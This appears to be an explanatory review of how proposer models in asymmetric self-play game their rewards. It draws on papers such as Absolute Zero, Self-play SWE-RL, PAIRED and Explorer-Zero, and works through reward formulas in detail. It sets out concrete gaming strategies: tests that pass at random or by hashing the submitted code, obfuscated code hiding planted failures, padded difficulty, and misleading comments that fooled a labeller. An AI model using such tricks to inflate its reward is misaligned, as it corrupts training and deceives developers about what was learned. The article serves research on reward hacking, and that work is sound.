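# How Models That Write Their Own Training Tasks Game Their Rewards

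## What a task proposer is and what counts as gaming its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. A scoring program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward behavior more likely. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. AI developers now train language models this way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This training requires someone to write a large supply of problems.

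In asymmetric self-play, one model, the proposer, writes tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them and learns from the results. The two have different jobs, unlike the players in a game of chess, though a single network often does both jobs under different prompts. Papers also call the proposer the teacher, challenger, questioner or conjecturer, and the solver the student or prover.

### One round of the loop

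*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built a system of this kind around short Python programs, and several later experiments reuse its design. In the simplest of its three task types, the proposer receives a prompt containing a few of its earlier tasks, then writes a new program and an input for it. A code executor runs the program and records the output as the correct answer. The solver sees the program and the input, but not the output, and has to predict what the program returns. It makes several attempts, and a verifier marks each one right or wrong. The verifier here uses Python to compare each prediction with the recorded output, while other systems use a test suite or a proof checker.

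A filter between the executor and the solver usually decides which proposed tasks enter the solver's training pool. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) calls this filter the gate. The paper's strict version of the gate admits a program only if it runs without error and gives the same output on two separate runs.

The verifier's marks then feed two rewards. The solver earns reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward usually depends on the solve rate, the fraction of attempts that the verifier accepts. If the solver makes k attempts, and v_j is 1 when attempt j passes and 0 when it fails, the solve rate is

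s = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_k) / k

so two passes in eight attempts give s = 0.25. A common choice for the proposer is a difficulty reward of 1 − s, with nothing for tasks that the solver always or never solves, and *Absolute Zero* uses a formula of this type. The training algorithm updates both roles and the next round starts. The solver gains when attempts succeed, the proposer gains when most of them fail, and the hope is that this tension keeps the tasks just beyond what the solver can do reliably.

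### Why developers want such loops

Few people can write good problems, and they work slowly. Zhao and colleagues doubt that hand-built problem collections can keep pace with the models that train on them. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) assume that developers are exhausting most high-quality sources of human data.

Fixed collections also become less useful as the solver improves. A task that the solver always gets right offers no contrast between good and bad attempts, so the solver can't learn from it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability drawn from real software projects, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. SWE-Bench Pro is a test set, but there is little reason to think a training set of similar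 difficulty would stay useful much longer.

Problems that are too hard also don't help, because if every attempt fails, no attempt earns reward and the solver doesn't improve. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, therefore use a proposer to write easier problems related to ones the solver cannot yet solve. In their experiments, the solver soon ran out of useful tasks from a frozen proposer, which writes tasks but never trains. This is a reason to train the proposer too, which requires giving it a reward.

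Zhao and colleagues report that two 7-billion-parameter models gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics after training only on programming tasks they had set themselves. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), one model planted bugs in real software and then repaired them, and it gained 10.4 and 7.8 points on two tests of software repair. These gains come from the whole training loop, so it is unclear how much came from training the proposer.

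### Learning value and its substitutes

A developer would like the proposer to maximise the learning value of its tasks, which is how much training on a task improves the solver on problems people care about. If A(θ) is the accuracy of a solver with parameters θ on those problems, and θ′ is its parameters after training on a task x, then the learning value of x is A(θ′) − A(θ). *CompassPlay* (2026) uses a similar measure, the drop in the solver's error on a set of reference problems after one small training step on the task.

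A task's learning value depends on the solver and on what the developer wants it to learn. Adding fractions can teach one solver a lot and a better one nothing, and a puzzle about chess endings may have no value for a developer who cares about software. Learning value is also a difference between two solvers, one that trained on the task and one that did not, and an ordinary round produces only the first. Developers could train a second copy without the task each time and compare the two, but that would take a lot of compute, and the effect of a single task is usually too small to see. The basic loop therefore relies on substitutes instead of measuring learning value.

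One substitute is the verifier's verdict, but as *CompassPlay* points out, a verdict shows only whether an answer is correct, not whether training on the task would help. Another is the solve rate. Zhao and colleagues define their proposer's reward in general terms as the improvement they expect from training on the task, but calculate it only from the solve rate. When no program can check the answers, the substitutes are weaker. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, treat the solver's most frequent answer as the correct one. *J-Zero* (2026) has a judge model score the solver's responses and rewards the proposer more when the average score is low. It also adds penalties, because rewarding difficulty alone might produce repetitive or malformed tasks.

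Basing the proposer's reward on the solve rate is reasonable, because this sort of training can use tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails. But a middling solve rate is closer to a precondition for learning than to evidence of it. Yu and colleagues argue that the value of self-written tasks can decline over a run without a clear sign in standard evaluations.

Gaming means raising the measured reward in ways that do not raise learning value. This definition is about what training produces, regardless of what, if anything, the model is trying to do.

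### Three tasks with the same reward

Suppose the proposer writes three tasks, the solver makes eight attempts at each, and two attempts pass every time.

The first is a fair, hard counting problem. The solver gets it right in the two attempts out of eight where it subtracts the cases it has counted twice. Training makes that step, which is useful in other counting problems, more likely.

The second is a programming task whose test draws a random number and passes a quarter of the time, whatever code the solver submits. Wei and colleagues describe such a test in an appendix on how a proposer could, in theory, exploit their system, though they did not observe one. They also show that requiring a test to give the same verdict every time it runs on the same code would not rule this out. The test could compute its "random" number from the text of the submitted code, so that each submission gets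 a fixed but arbitrary result. Two of the eight attempts pass by luck, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever they contain. Since passing has nothing to do with content, these adjustments cancel out on average and only add noise to the training.

The third task is to count the ways four people can sit around a table. The answer is 24 if the chairs are numbered, 6 if rotations of an arrangement count as the same, and 3 if mirror images do too. The task doesn't specify which reading to use, but the answer key has 3, and a quarter of the attempts use that reading. Training may well push the solver towards answering 3 here, so the solve rate can rise. But the solver could already do the arithmetic under each reading, and it has learned only which convention this key follows.

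The proposer receives a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for each task, but only the first task improves the solver. A different reward curve would not help, because any reward calculated from the solve rate alone is the same for tasks with the same solve rate.

The tie ends as the solver gets better at the counting problem. If its solve rate climbs to 0.9, the reward for a problem of that type falls to 0.1, while the reward for the random test stays at 0.75. An honest proposer has to keep finding new things that the solver cannot quite do, whereas one that sets random tests can keep reusing them. Wei and colleagues call a strategy of this kind dominant because the proposer collects its best reward regardless of what the solver does. They contrast this with Go and chess, where the rules are fixed and more self-play can be expected to produce stronger players. A proposer writes part of the rules,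 so self-play taken to its limit may teach the solver nothing.

### Accident, selection and learned exploitation

A pool can be full of bad tasks even if the proposer hasn't learned to game its reward. Bad tasks get there in three ways, which need different fixes.

Some broken tasks are accidents. People often write them without being rewarded for it. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because the tests require details that aren't in the instructions. The original programmers wrote those tests to check one particular change, not to defeat a model. A language model that writes tasks will make similar mistakes even before it is trained as a proposer.

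Selecting tasks by low solve rate then concentrates the mistakes, because broken tasks tend to have low solve rates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows this with no proposer involved. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, each already screened by three experts. OpenAI took the 138 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, which is about 16% of the whole set if the rest are sound. OpenAI did not audit the rest in the same way, so the exact difference in flaw rates is unknown, but a problem that a model always passes is unlikely to have a test that rejects correct solutions.

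In learned exploitation, the proposer itself changes. Flawed tasks earn reward, so training makes the proposer more likely to write similar tasks, and the flaw rate rises with each round.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report data relevant to all three in *Questioning the Questions*. They studied R-Zero, a system in which the proposer writes mathematics questions without an answer key and the solver's majority answer is treated as correct. They sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had a much stronger model judge whether each was valid, meaning free of ambiguity, missing conditions and contradictions. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps only questions on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree, and among the fifth-round questions that passed this filter, 27.64% were valid. The filter does not change the proposer,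 so this further drop comes from which questions are kept. The filter removes clear questions that the solver can do as too easy, because nearly all the answers agree, but keeps ambiguous questions because they split the answers.

The fall from 76.5% to 39.5% is harder to interpret. The proposer may have learned to exploit its reward, or it may simply have moved towards harder questions and made more mistakes on them. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison, for example with a proposer trained for the same number of rounds on a reward that invalid questions cannot earn.

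Whatever their origin, the invalid questions did damage. Li and colleagues trained a solver on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid, and trained another on the same set after the stronger model had repaired those 507. The solver with the repaired set finished at 49.91 on an average of seven mathematics tests, against 46.54 for the other. The untrained model scored 46.17, so with two-fifths of the questions invalid, nearly all the benefit of training disappeared. (The stronger model may have improved the questions in other ways while repairing them, which would make the comparison somewhat too favourable to validity.)

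A proposer can game its reward without intending to. Dharna and colleagues recount a case from ACES, a system that prompts one model for programming puzzles, has a second model label the skills each puzzle needs, and files the puzzles in an archive with a slot for every combination of skills. In one run, the first model wrote simple, unrelated scripts and put comments at the top claiming that they needed advanced skills. The labeller repeated the claims, and the archive filled up. Dharna and colleagues call this lying, but it could also have happened without intent, because the archive kept whatever the labeller placed in an empty slot, and puzzles with inflated comments landed in empty slots. Training by reward doesn't require intent either. A proposer that happens to write an ambiguous question and earns 0.75 for it becomes slightly more likely to write another.

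Blind trial and error can only strengthen what the proposer already produces occasionally. Proposers constantly write ambiguous questions by accident, but they probably don't accidentally write tests that compute a verdict from the text of the solver's code. Wei and colleagues suggest that a proposer with no awareness of its own situation might never devise such a test, however capable it was.

### The signals open to gaming

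Every substitute for learning value gives the proposer something to push on.

- Tests and executors decide what counts as correct. A proposer that writes its own tests, or programs whose output varies from run to run, has a hand in the verdict.
- Difficulty estimates respond to anything that makes the solver fail. Wei and colleagues mention long multiplication, where a proposer can reach any solve rate it likes by adding digits, and chains of unrelated problems that the solver must get right all at once. These tasks are perfectly valid, and the solver may still gain very little from them. Bailey and colleagues report a drift towards needlessly convoluted problems in theorem proving.
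- Votes and judges replace the verifier where no program can check an answer. An ambiguous question splits a vote in the same way as a hard one, and a judge model may respond to how a text presents itself, as the ACES labeller did.
- Measures of progress come closest to learning value, and a proposer can game these too. One version of *CompassPlay* paid the proposer when training on a new theorem would push the solver in the same direction as training on a theorem it had already proved. The proposer could see the old theorem in its prompt, and it learned to hand back copies with the names changed.

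## Choosing the teacher's reward: lessons from games and simulated robots

Anyone who builds a self-play loop has to decide what to reward the proposer for. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers working on games and simulated robots tried the main options, using small neural networks that moved through mazes or pushed blocks around a table. Their findings about incentives are more useful today than their performance figures, which are out of date. The incentive findings mostly come from working out which task earns the most reward under a given formula, and the answer can be the same whether the proposer places walls in a maze or writes Python.

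### Rewarding failure alone

The simplest option is to reward the proposer when the solver does badly. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a grid maze where the proposer places the goal, the solver's starting point and up to 50 wall blocks. The solver earns reward for reaching the goal, and the proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average reward.

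Under this formula, the proposer gets the highest possible reward by walling off the goal completely. The solver then scores zero, the lowest possible score, however much it trains. A hard but solvable maze gives the proposer the same reward only until the solver learns the way through, so the formula pushes the proposer towards impossible levels and gives it no incentive to leave them.

In the experiment, solvers trained against this proposer and solvers trained on random layouts could solve mazes of about the same length. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with a simulated hopping robot, where the proposer could apply extra twisting forces to the joints. They gradually raised the cap on these forces over 300 rounds of training. Once the cap reached its maximum, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

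### Alice and Bob

One way to rule out impossible tasks is to make the proposer carry them out. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, did this with a proposer, Alice, and a solver, Bob, that take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In one version of the game the world resets, and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice left it. In the other, Bob takes over where Alice stopped and has to restore the original state. The rewards are

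R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and γ is a scaling factor. The two share a limit of t_max steps, and if Bob fails, t_B counts as t_max − t_A.

Alice's reward rises with Bob's time, so it favours tasks that Bob finds hard. Subtracting t_A keeps Alice from earning more just by making tasks longer. Suppose γ = 1, the limit is 80 steps, and Alice walks 35 steps down a corridor, which Bob repeats in 35. Alice earns nothing, because the reward counts only the steps Bob takes beyond Alice's. Without the subtraction, Alice would earn 35 for a task Bob has already mastered, and could earn more by walking further.

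The subtraction also affects Alice's reward when Bob fails. In that case t_B = 80 − t_A, so Alice's reward is 80 − 2t_A, or zero if that is negative. Alice earns 60 if Bob fails a 10-step task, 20 if Bob fails a 30-step task, and nothing if Bob fails a task of 40 steps or more. Its best choice is therefore the shortest task that Bob can't do, which is likely to be only slightly beyond Bob's current ability.

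Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw roughly this progression in a small maze with a light switch, a key and a door. Alice at first touched none of these objects, then set tasks that involved one of them, and later two and three. When Alice acted at random, her tasks never involved more than one.

They also argue that if neither side can gain by changing its own play, Bob must take the quickest route between any two states. If Bob were slow on some route, Alice could earn more reward by setting it as a task. The argument assumes a finite, deterministic world and a Bob that stores a separate choice for every pair of states, so it gives no guarantee for neural networks. In practice Alice can settle on a narrow set of tasks, because its reward depends on each task's difficulty, not on the variety of tasks. In a simulation of a swimming worm, Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction.

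The version in which Bob has to undo Alice's actions has another weakness, because the way back may be much harder or easier than the way out. If it is harder, Alice can coast down a hill and leave Bob to climb it, having shown only that the descent is possible. If it is easier, Bob gets little practice at the difficult part. In one test task, driving a car up out of a valley, Alice would have had to climb and Bob could have coasted back to the start. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the version with resets for that task, so that Bob had to climb too.

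Their maze experiments also show that Alice's reward only loosely tracks how much a task helps Bob learn. The target task always began in the dark, so Bob needed practice at turning the light on. In one experiment, 30% of the self-play episodes began with the light off, and the formula for Alice's reward was the same whether Bob had to restore the starting state or repeat Alice's actions. Bob did well when it had to restore the starting state, because that usually meant a lit room. It did poorly when it had to repeat Alice's actions, because the light was usually on already.

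### A reward table for a robot arm

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) used the version with resets to train a simulated robot arm. Alice moves objects around a table for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement becomes the goal. Bob then starts from the original arrangement and tries to reproduce Alice's. Each episode has up to five goals, and Alice's reward for each is as follows:

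| Alice's goal | Bob's result | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | No attempt | 0, and the episode ends |
| Valid, inside the work area | Success | 1 |
| Valid, inside the work area | Failure | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Valid, outside the work area | Success | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Valid, outside the work area | Failure | 1 − 3 + 5 = 3 |

A goal is invalid if an object has fallen off the table or if Alice has moved nothing, since Bob could then succeed without acting. Ending the episode also deprives Alice of any reward from later goals. The single point for a valid goal gives Alice a reason to move things even when Bob can solve every goal it sets, and the 5 points favour goals that Bob can't yet reach. The work area is the space within range of both the gripper and the camera. The 3-point penalty discourages Alice from beating Bob by leaving objects where Bob can't see or reach them.

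The penalty doesn't fully remove that incentive. If Bob solves a fraction p of the goals inside the work area, such a goal earns Alice 6 − 5p on average, while a goal outside it that Bob always fails earns her 3. Once p is above 0.6, the outside goal earns her more. Also, after Bob's first failure in an episode, the rules count all his remaining turns as failures without running them, so Alice earns 6 for any valid goal inside the work area, even an easy one.

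Despite both gaps, Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks without training on the test tasks. Solvers that trained directly on those tasks, following a hand-designed schedule from easy versions to hard ones, never learned to lift or stack. Alice's reward only partly explains Bob's success. When Bob failed a goal, it also trained by imitating the movements Alice had used to reach that goal, and without this imitation Bob solved none of the test tasks.

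Alice's reward in this system has no term for time. Plappert and colleagues compared this reward with the 2017 formula and found very similar performance. A likely reason is that Alice's turn has a fixed length, 100 steps in the experiments with blocks, so tasks can't keep getting longer.

### Regret as the gap between two solvers

Acting out a task works when the task is a state to reach. It is less natural when the proposer designs a whole maze, and for that case Dennis and colleagues used a second solver. Their method, PAIRED, trains two solvers on the same levels. The protagonist is the one the developer wants to improve, and the antagonist is there for comparison. Regret is the amount by which a solver falls short of the best possible score on a level. Since the best possible score is usually unknown, the antagonist's score stands in for it:

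regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

where U is the total reward a solver collects on the level. The proposer's reward is this difference.

In their maze, a solver that reaches the goal scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), and one that doesn't scores zero. The four levels below are made-up examples with a limit of 250 steps. The last two columns show the proposer's reward under each scheme.

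| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Reward for failure alone | Reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | fails, 0 | fails, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 25 steps, 0.91 | 25 steps, 0.91 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Short maze | 50 steps, 0.82 | fails, 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Long maze | 150 steps, 0.46 | fails, 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

A proposer rewarded only for the protagonist's failure earns the same from three of these levels, including the impossible one. With regret as the reward, it earns no more from the impossible level than from the trivial one. It earns more from the short maze than from the long one because the antagonist gets through the short maze faster. As with Alice's time, this reward favours the easiest level that the protagonist fails.

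PAIRED's protagonists did better than the other solvers in mazes they had never seen. They reached the goal of a labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for solvers trained against the failure-only proposer and 0% for those trained on random layouts. In another difficult maze, the protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials and the other solvers in none.

A proposer can still raise the gap without making its levels more useful. Suppose the goal is behind one of four identical doors, and a solver has time to open only one. An agent that happens to have learned the right door scores close to 1, while one that has to guess averages about a quarter of that, so most of the regret remains however long the protagonist trains. PAIRED might encourage such levels, because the proposer and the antagonist are both rewarded for regret and could learn to switch to a new door together.

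Unequal conditions have a similar effect. Dennis and colleagues considered giving the protagonist less time than the antagonist, hoping for a less noisy signal. Any maze that could be solved within the antagonist's time limit but not the protagonist's would then produce regret, even if the protagonist navigated perfectly.

The way they estimate regret can also be gamed. Each solver makes several attempts at a level, and the estimate is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. Luck inflates this difference. If every attempt has a 25% chance of passing whatever the agent does, the best of eight attempts averages 0.90 and the mean is 0.25, so two identical agents show an estimated regret of 0.65.

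The estimate can also be too low. If the antagonist stops improving, the proposer earns nothing for building solvable levels that defeat both agents. To guard against this, Dennis and colleagues tried using the best-performing agent in a population as the antagonist, but the resulting solvers did worse than those trained with a fixed antagonist.

### Scores that stopped tracking regret

Many later methods dropped both the antagonist and the trained proposer. They generate levels at random or by altering earlier ones, give each a score that is supposed to approximate regret, and train the solver on those with high scores. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the two most common scores, both of which depend on the solver's forecast, at each step, of the reward still to come. Maximum Monte Carlo is the best return the solver has ever achieved on the level minus its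 average forecast across all steps. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceed the forecast.

Rutherford and colleagues tested these scores in a simulator where a robot navigates around obstacles. They gathered 2,500 levels, with the solver's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. For each level, they calculated p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. This is zero when the solver always or never completes the level and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time, so they use it to measure how much the solver could learn.

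Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with p(1 − p) and correlated slightly with the success rate itself. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but with so much scatter that it prioritized mastered levels alongside useful ones. As a result, the solver already succeeded on average between 84% and 97% of the time on the levels these methods kept, and the average p(1 − p) was only 0.01 or 0.02. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is the solver's poor forecasts of its own results, since the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

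This was a measurement failure rather than gaming, because no proposer was learning from the scores. A proposer that did could have earned reward by building levels the solver had already mastered. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses positive value loss as its stand-in for regret.

Regret itself did fairly well in the study. In this simulator a program can check whether a level has a solution, so Rutherford and colleagues discarded the impossible levels and ranked the rest by failure rate, 1 − p, which is then close to true regret. Solvers trained on the top-ranked levels did about as well as those trained on levels with a high p(1 − p), and both groups did better on their hardest levels than solvers from the older methods. When impossible levels stayed in, the same ranking did badly because it put them at the top. Rewarding failure can therefore work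 if something else guarantees that a solution exists. These experiments covered only deterministic worlds in which an attempt either succeeds or fails.

### Making the proposer solve the task first

A program can check whether a maze has a way through, but most tasks for language models have no such check. A demonstration can take its place, as it did with Alice. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to language-model agents that do household chores and science experiments in text-based simulations, or operate simulated apps for things like music and shopping.

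The proposer starts without a task. It explores, declares what it intends to do, does it, and then writes an instruction that describes the result. The system saves the final state of the simulation, resets the world, gives the solver only the instruction, and checks whether the solver's final state matches the saved one. The proposer can also mark subtasks along the way. The system saves the state at each one and gives partial reward to a solver that reaches some of these states but fails the whole task.

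For a valid task, the proposer's reward is

R = (1 − |2s − 1|) + 0.3K + 0.3D

where s is the solve rate over eight attempts, K is the number of subtasks, leaving out repeats, and D is the number of different kinds of action the proposer used. The part in brackets reaches its maximum of 1 when the solver succeeds half the time. Invalid tasks earn nothing.

To measure the benefit of acting first, Liu and colleagues compared this proposer with one that wrote tasks from a description of the environment. On ScienceWorld, the science simulation, the solver's success rate was 24.7% after training on tasks from the proposer that acted first and 4.8% after training on tasks from the other. The untrained model scored 7.0%, so training on the other proposer's tasks appears to have made the solver worse. On AppWorld, the app simulation, the rates were 45.8% and 29.5%. The two setups also differed in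 how they checked answers. Without a demonstration there was no saved state to check against, so the system used the most common final state among the solver's attempts as the answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better answer key.

Adding subtasks raised the scores to 42.9% and 59.7%. Training on AppWorld's human-written tasks gave 62.7%, so the self-written tasks came close.

The demonstration guarantees that the saved state is reachable from the starting state with the available actions and within the proposer's step limit, which rules out the equivalent of a walled-in goal. But following the instruction may not lead to that state. Suppose the proposer puts a mug on a shelf and writes "tidy away the mug". A solver that puts it in a cupboard follows the instruction but fails. If half the attempts choose the shelf, the solve rate is 0.5 and the difficulty term reaches its maximum.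 Liu and colleagues remove one source of such mismatches in the household and science simulations by ignoring which of several identical objects the solver used. On AppWorld, the share of proposals they counted as well-posed rose from 56% to 77% over training, so almost a quarter still had some defect.

Subtasks can have the same problem. In one example from late in training, the proposer described one subtask as creating a playlist and adding suitable songs, but the playlist was still empty in the saved state. The proposer had also marked logging in as a subtask, although its prompt told it not to, and the system's filter didn't catch this. Each subtask adds 0.3 to the reward, so four of them are worth more than a perfect solve rate.

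This could lead a proposer to pad its tasks with pointless steps, and the average number of declared subtasks did rise from about 0.8 to 2.3. But when Liu and colleagues traced which steps contributed to the final result on AppWorld, the share that did was higher with the subtask reward than without it, so any padding did not dominate.

A demonstration is also weak evidence of skill, because the proposer may have reached its final state by accident. A block that Alice topples by chance can land at an odd angle, and Bob then has to match its position to within 4 centimetres and its rotation to within about 11 degrees. Plappert and colleagues therefore had Bob imitate Alice only on goals that Bob had failed, because Alice's route might well have been worse than Bob's on goals Bob could already reach.

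Who controls the check also matters. Explorer-Zero compares states that the simulator records and the proposer can't change. If the proposer wrote its own test, as in some programming systems, a demonstration would prove much less. For example, a test that gave random verdicts would soon accept one of the proposer's own attempts.

The method also needs an environment that developers can reset and whose states they can save and compare. Liu and colleagues note that the live web doesn't meet this requirement. A proposer that has to finish every task itself also can't deliberately set one beyond its ability, which is a drawback when the aim is to reach target problems that neither model can solve yet.

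## What a reward based on the solver's success rate encourages

Many self-play systems for language models accept any task that passes a validity check, without requiring the proposer to solve it, and reward the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds. A little algebra is enough to work out which tasks earn the most.

### The most rewarding level of difficulty

The proposer that Zhao and colleagues trained in *Absolute Zero* receives

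r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

where s is the solve rate over eight attempts. Wei and colleagues adapted this formula for Self-play SWE-RL, their system for planting and repairing bugs in real software. Their proposer receives

r = 1 − (1 + α)s if 0 < s < 1, and r = −α if s = 0 or s = 1

with α = 0.8, again over eight attempts. A bug that fails the validity checks earns −1, so a valid bug of the wrong difficulty still scores slightly better than a broken one.

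Both formulas give higher rewards for lower solve rates, as long as the solver succeeds at least once. But the solve rate is estimated from only a few attempts, so the proposer usually gets no reward for a task that the solver can almost never do. If the solver has a 1% chance of passing a task, for example, all eight attempts will fail 92% of the time.

To find the best difficulty, let p be the true success probability of a task, meaning the chance that any one attempt passes, and let G be the number of attempts. On average the solve rate equals p, so the average of 1 − s is 1 − p. This average includes a reward of 1 for the cases in which every attempt fails, but the proposer actually gets 0 in those cases. They occur with probability (1 − p)^G, so the expected reward under the *Absolute Zero* formula is

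R(p) = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^G

(The cases in which every attempt passes need no correction, because 1 − s is already 0.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the best success probability:

p* = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1))

For eight attempts, p* is about 0.257 and the expected reward there is about 0.65.

| True success probability | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.07 |
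| 0.10 | 43% | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.63 |
| 0.257 | 9% | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | almost 0% | 0.10 |

The penalty in Self-play SWE-RL doesn't push the proposer towards safer, easier tasks, because the second formula is the first one multiplied by 1 + α, with α then subtracted. This is true at every solve rate, including 0 and 1, so both formulas rank valid tasks in the same order and have the same optimum. With α = 0.8, the expected reward at the optimum is about 0.37. The value of α matters only relative to the fixed −1 for invalid bugs. Wei and colleagues put the optimal solve rate at around 0.2, a little below the exact figure, but the reward curve is so flat near its peak that the difference hardly affects the reward.

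The optimal success rate depends on the number of attempts. It is 0.37 with 4 attempts, 0.17 with 16, and 0.06 with 64. The difficulty that the proposer aims for is therefore partly a by-product of how much compute the developer uses on each task. The derivation does not consider how much the solver learns from tasks of that difficulty.

### A test that passes at random

In Self-play SWE-RL, the proposer has some control over how the solver's repairs are judged. It can't add its own tests, because the system uses the software's existing test files and restores them to their original version before judging a repair. But it chooses which of these files to use, and it writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their output. Wei and colleagues point out that a proposer free to modify the tests could write one that ignores the solver's code and passes with probability p*,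 which would earn the proposer the maximum expected reward on every such task. They call this proposer the dominant challenger. The solver gets +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, so its average reward would stay at about −0.49 however long it trained.

An honest proposer could in principle earn as much, but it would have to predict how often the solver will pass each new task, and it will often be wrong. If half its tasks have a success probability of 0.05 and half 0.5, its average reward is 0.39 under the *Absolute Zero* formula, compared with 0.65 for the random test. Tasks of the right difficulty also earn less reward as the solver improves, while the random test never needs adjusting.

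Training would reinforce the switch. Zhao and colleagues compare each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, and reinforce outputs that score above it. If a proposer's honest tasks have an average reward of 0.39, an occasional random test will usually score above the average, so the proposer becomes more likely to write another. Once nearly all its tasks are random tests, the average is 0.65. No other kind of task has a higher expected reward, so training doesn't move the proposer back towards honest ones.

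### Rules against random tests, and ways around them

Requiring tests to be deterministic would not stop this, because a test can base its verdict on the text of the submitted code. Wei and colleagues do this with a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The trick works as long as the solver's attempts differ. If all eight were identical, they would all pass or all fail, and the proposer would receive the penalty.

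A solver that can run the hashed test before submitting could also get past it by adding a meaningless comment and trying again until it passes, which would take about four tries on average. To prevent this, the proposer would have to put the hash somewhere the solver doesn't look. In Self-play SWE-RL, that could be the test script or the program that reads its output, since neither is part of the solver's instructions.

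A second rule is that the original, working code must pass the test. The proposer can get around this by storing a hash of that code in the test and always passing code that matches it. The solver's only sure way to pass is then to restore the original character for character. Any other correct repair is no more likely to pass than a wrong one.

The developer could also prevent the proposer from controlling the tests. In that case, Wei and colleagues suggest, the proposer could move the randomness into the software. It would add a function that sometimes returns a wrong result or raises an error, then obfuscate the whole codebase by rewriting it so that it still runs but is practically unreadable. If the obfuscation is good enough, the solver can't find the function and can't raise its chance of passing above p*.

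They add in a footnote that this last strategy is not technically dominant. The solver can still take away the proposer's reward, for example by breaking the code so that every attempt fails. But the solver would lose reward too, so its best response is to leave the code alone. The proposer's success is therefore not guaranteed, because it depends on the solver acting in its own interest, though the solver probably would in training.

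Wei and colleagues think such behaviour is hard to rule out in theory as long as the proposer can write arbitrary programs. Their argument is about what automatic rules can exclude, though. An auditor who read a sample of the tasks would probably notice a bug report that came with an unreadable rewrite of the entire codebase.

### One skill, made harder and harder

The proposer in *Absolute Zero* doesn't write tests, because Python computes the correct answer to each task. Wei and colleagues argue that even a proposer with this little freedom can find one setting that controls difficulty and keep adjusting it. They call such a proposer the tunnel-vision challenger.

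The first example is long multiplication, where the proposer can keep adding digits. The solver presumably can't learn to multiply numbers of unlimited length, so there will always be some length at which it succeeds about a quarter of the time. The proposer can then earn the maximum reward by setting problems of that length, while the solver practises nothing but multiplication.

The second example is a chain of separate problems that the solver must all get right. Suppose the solver gets each problem right 70% of the time, independently. A chain of 4 then has a success probability of 0.24, close to the optimum. To stay near it, the proposer needs a chain of 13 when the solver improves to 90% on each problem, and a chain of 135 at 99%. The proposer's expected reward stays at 0.65 throughout, even though it never introduces a new kind of problem. The solver does become more reliable, which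 has some value, but it gets less information from each verdict because a failure reveals little about which of 135 answers was wrong.

In software, the proposer could keep hiding the same type of bug under more and more obfuscation. Unlike random tests, these tasks are all valid, so a gate that checks only for correctness would accept them.

The rules of *Absolute Zero* also allow something close to a random test. A program could scramble its input through thousands of arithmetic steps and return the remainder after division by four. It would run without error and give the same output every time. A solver that can't follow the steps has to guess, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate that maximizes the proposer's expected reward with eight attempts. This strategy doesn't always work either, because a solver that always guessed the same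 number would pass or fail all eight attempts, and the proposer would get no reward.

Longer tasks are not necessarily a sign of gaming. Liu and colleagues expect the proposer in Explorer-Zero to compose longer sequences of subtasks as the solver improves, and regard this as a useful automatic curriculum. A longer task in a simulated set of apps may require the solver to find something in one app and use it in another, which it would not practise by doing the steps separately. A chain of unrelated arithmetic problems doesn't require the solver to connect the steps. The two kinds of task can have the same solve rate, so a developer has to look at the tasks to tell them apart.

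### Refusals that count as failures

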